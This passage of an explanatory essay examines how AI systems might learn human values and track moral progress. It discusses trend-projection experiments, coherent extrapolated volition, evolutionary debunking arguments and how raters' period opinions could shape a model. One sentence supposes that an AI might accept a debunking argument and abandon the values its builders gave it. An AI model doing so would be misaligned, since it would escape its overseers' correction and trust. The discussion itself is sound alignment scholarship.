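Projecting trends did slightly worse than keeping up, even at the Predict task, though the more complex projection did best at Coevolve. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, another training method, the complex projection did better than keeping up at both Follow and Predict. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and say their models seem to have limited ability to reflect historical trends. If the models also retain modern values, they may differ too little from one another for the tasks to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

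They also say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress. But in two of the three scores, they count resemblance to later centuries as success, so they are assuming that later values are better.

History gives little support to that assumption. In 1750, British ships carried several times as many Africans into slavery as a century earlier, so an AI that projected the trend would have expected, and perhaps recommended, still more slavery. France brought slavery back in 1802, and American slaveholders of Calhoun's generation praised what many of their predecessors had called an evil. An AI trained in 1940 on the recent direction of German opinion about Jews would have learned to continue it. To exclude such changes, the AI's builders would have to decide which changes were improvements, and they can't determine that from a trend.

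In 2004, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a standard that doesn't depend on dates. Under it, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. A change in values counts as an improvement if people would still accept it under those conditions. Hatred based on false stories about neighbours would probably fail this test.

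The effect of Yudkowsky's conditions on a Liverpool slave merchant is harder to predict. If he defended the trade only because he believed that the captives travelled in comfort, better information would change his mind. If he knew about their suffering and gave it little weight, more knowledge might only make him more efficient at the trade. Nobody has shown that people's wishes would converge under these conditions, or that the result would be the same regardless of the order in which people heard the arguments.

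The values people start from may also be unsound. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) describe someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief may still be true, but she no longer has good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments argue similarly that natural selection favoured moral values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, so their origin gives us no reason to trust them.

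Some versions criticise only particular values, such as the desire for revenge or the preference for our own species. Builders could respond by correcting those values before giving them to an AI. The most ambitious version says that all our values are deeply mistaken. If that is right, plans to have an AI work out the right values for itself are also in doubt, because we would use the same unreliable judgment to choose its method. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are very controversial. Even if they are unsound, an AI might accept one and abandon the values its builders gave it. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, which generally gives rival moral views a share of the influence, much as parties have seats in a parliament.

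Debunking arguments apply to culture as well as to evolution. Abolition succeeded in Britain partly because the Dissenters held the balance between two parties, and a balance of power doesn't track moral truth any better than natural selection does. The best reply is that people also examined the case for slavery and found it weak. An AI that reproduced moral change would therefore need to distinguish being persuaded by good reasons from being outvoted, threatened or misled.

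### Is culture harder to copy than drives?

Rapid moral change seems to give AI builders more to reproduce, since a list of drives leaves out much of what people value. But culture may be easier to obtain than the drives, because people write so much of it down.

The human genome has about three billion letters and would fit into roughly 750 megabytes. Talkie's training text takes up about a terabyte, more than a thousand times as much. Yet a computer can learn from a period's texts to express many of its moral judgments, while nobody can read a genome and write out the drives it produces. Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the groups of neurons his theory relies on to distinguish friends from enemies. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues more generally that AI researchers have largely mastered network design and learning rules but have hardly explored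 which training signals should drive learning.

That favours starting with culture, though the texts leave out much of what parents teach by smiling, frowning and setting an example. Byrnes's argument about wolves also suggests that an AI needs something to make it respond to what it learns. His argument is strongest for the brain-like AI he has in mind, which would learn mainly from rewards. Language models acquire much of their behaviour by imitating people who already had human drives, and are then trained with feedback, which is a different kind of reward. It is an open question whether this can produce lasting concern for people as well as the right words.

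If an AI can learn human values from text, the values it learns still depend heavily on the feedback it gets in training. A model built in 1750 would have had training text that included defences of the slave trade, but also sermons on treating others as you would like to be treated, and perhaps the Germantown Quakers' 1688 protest against slavery. It could have produced an argument against slavery. Raters who shared the opinions of their time would have marked that argument as a bad answer, and the next version of the model would have been less likely to give it.
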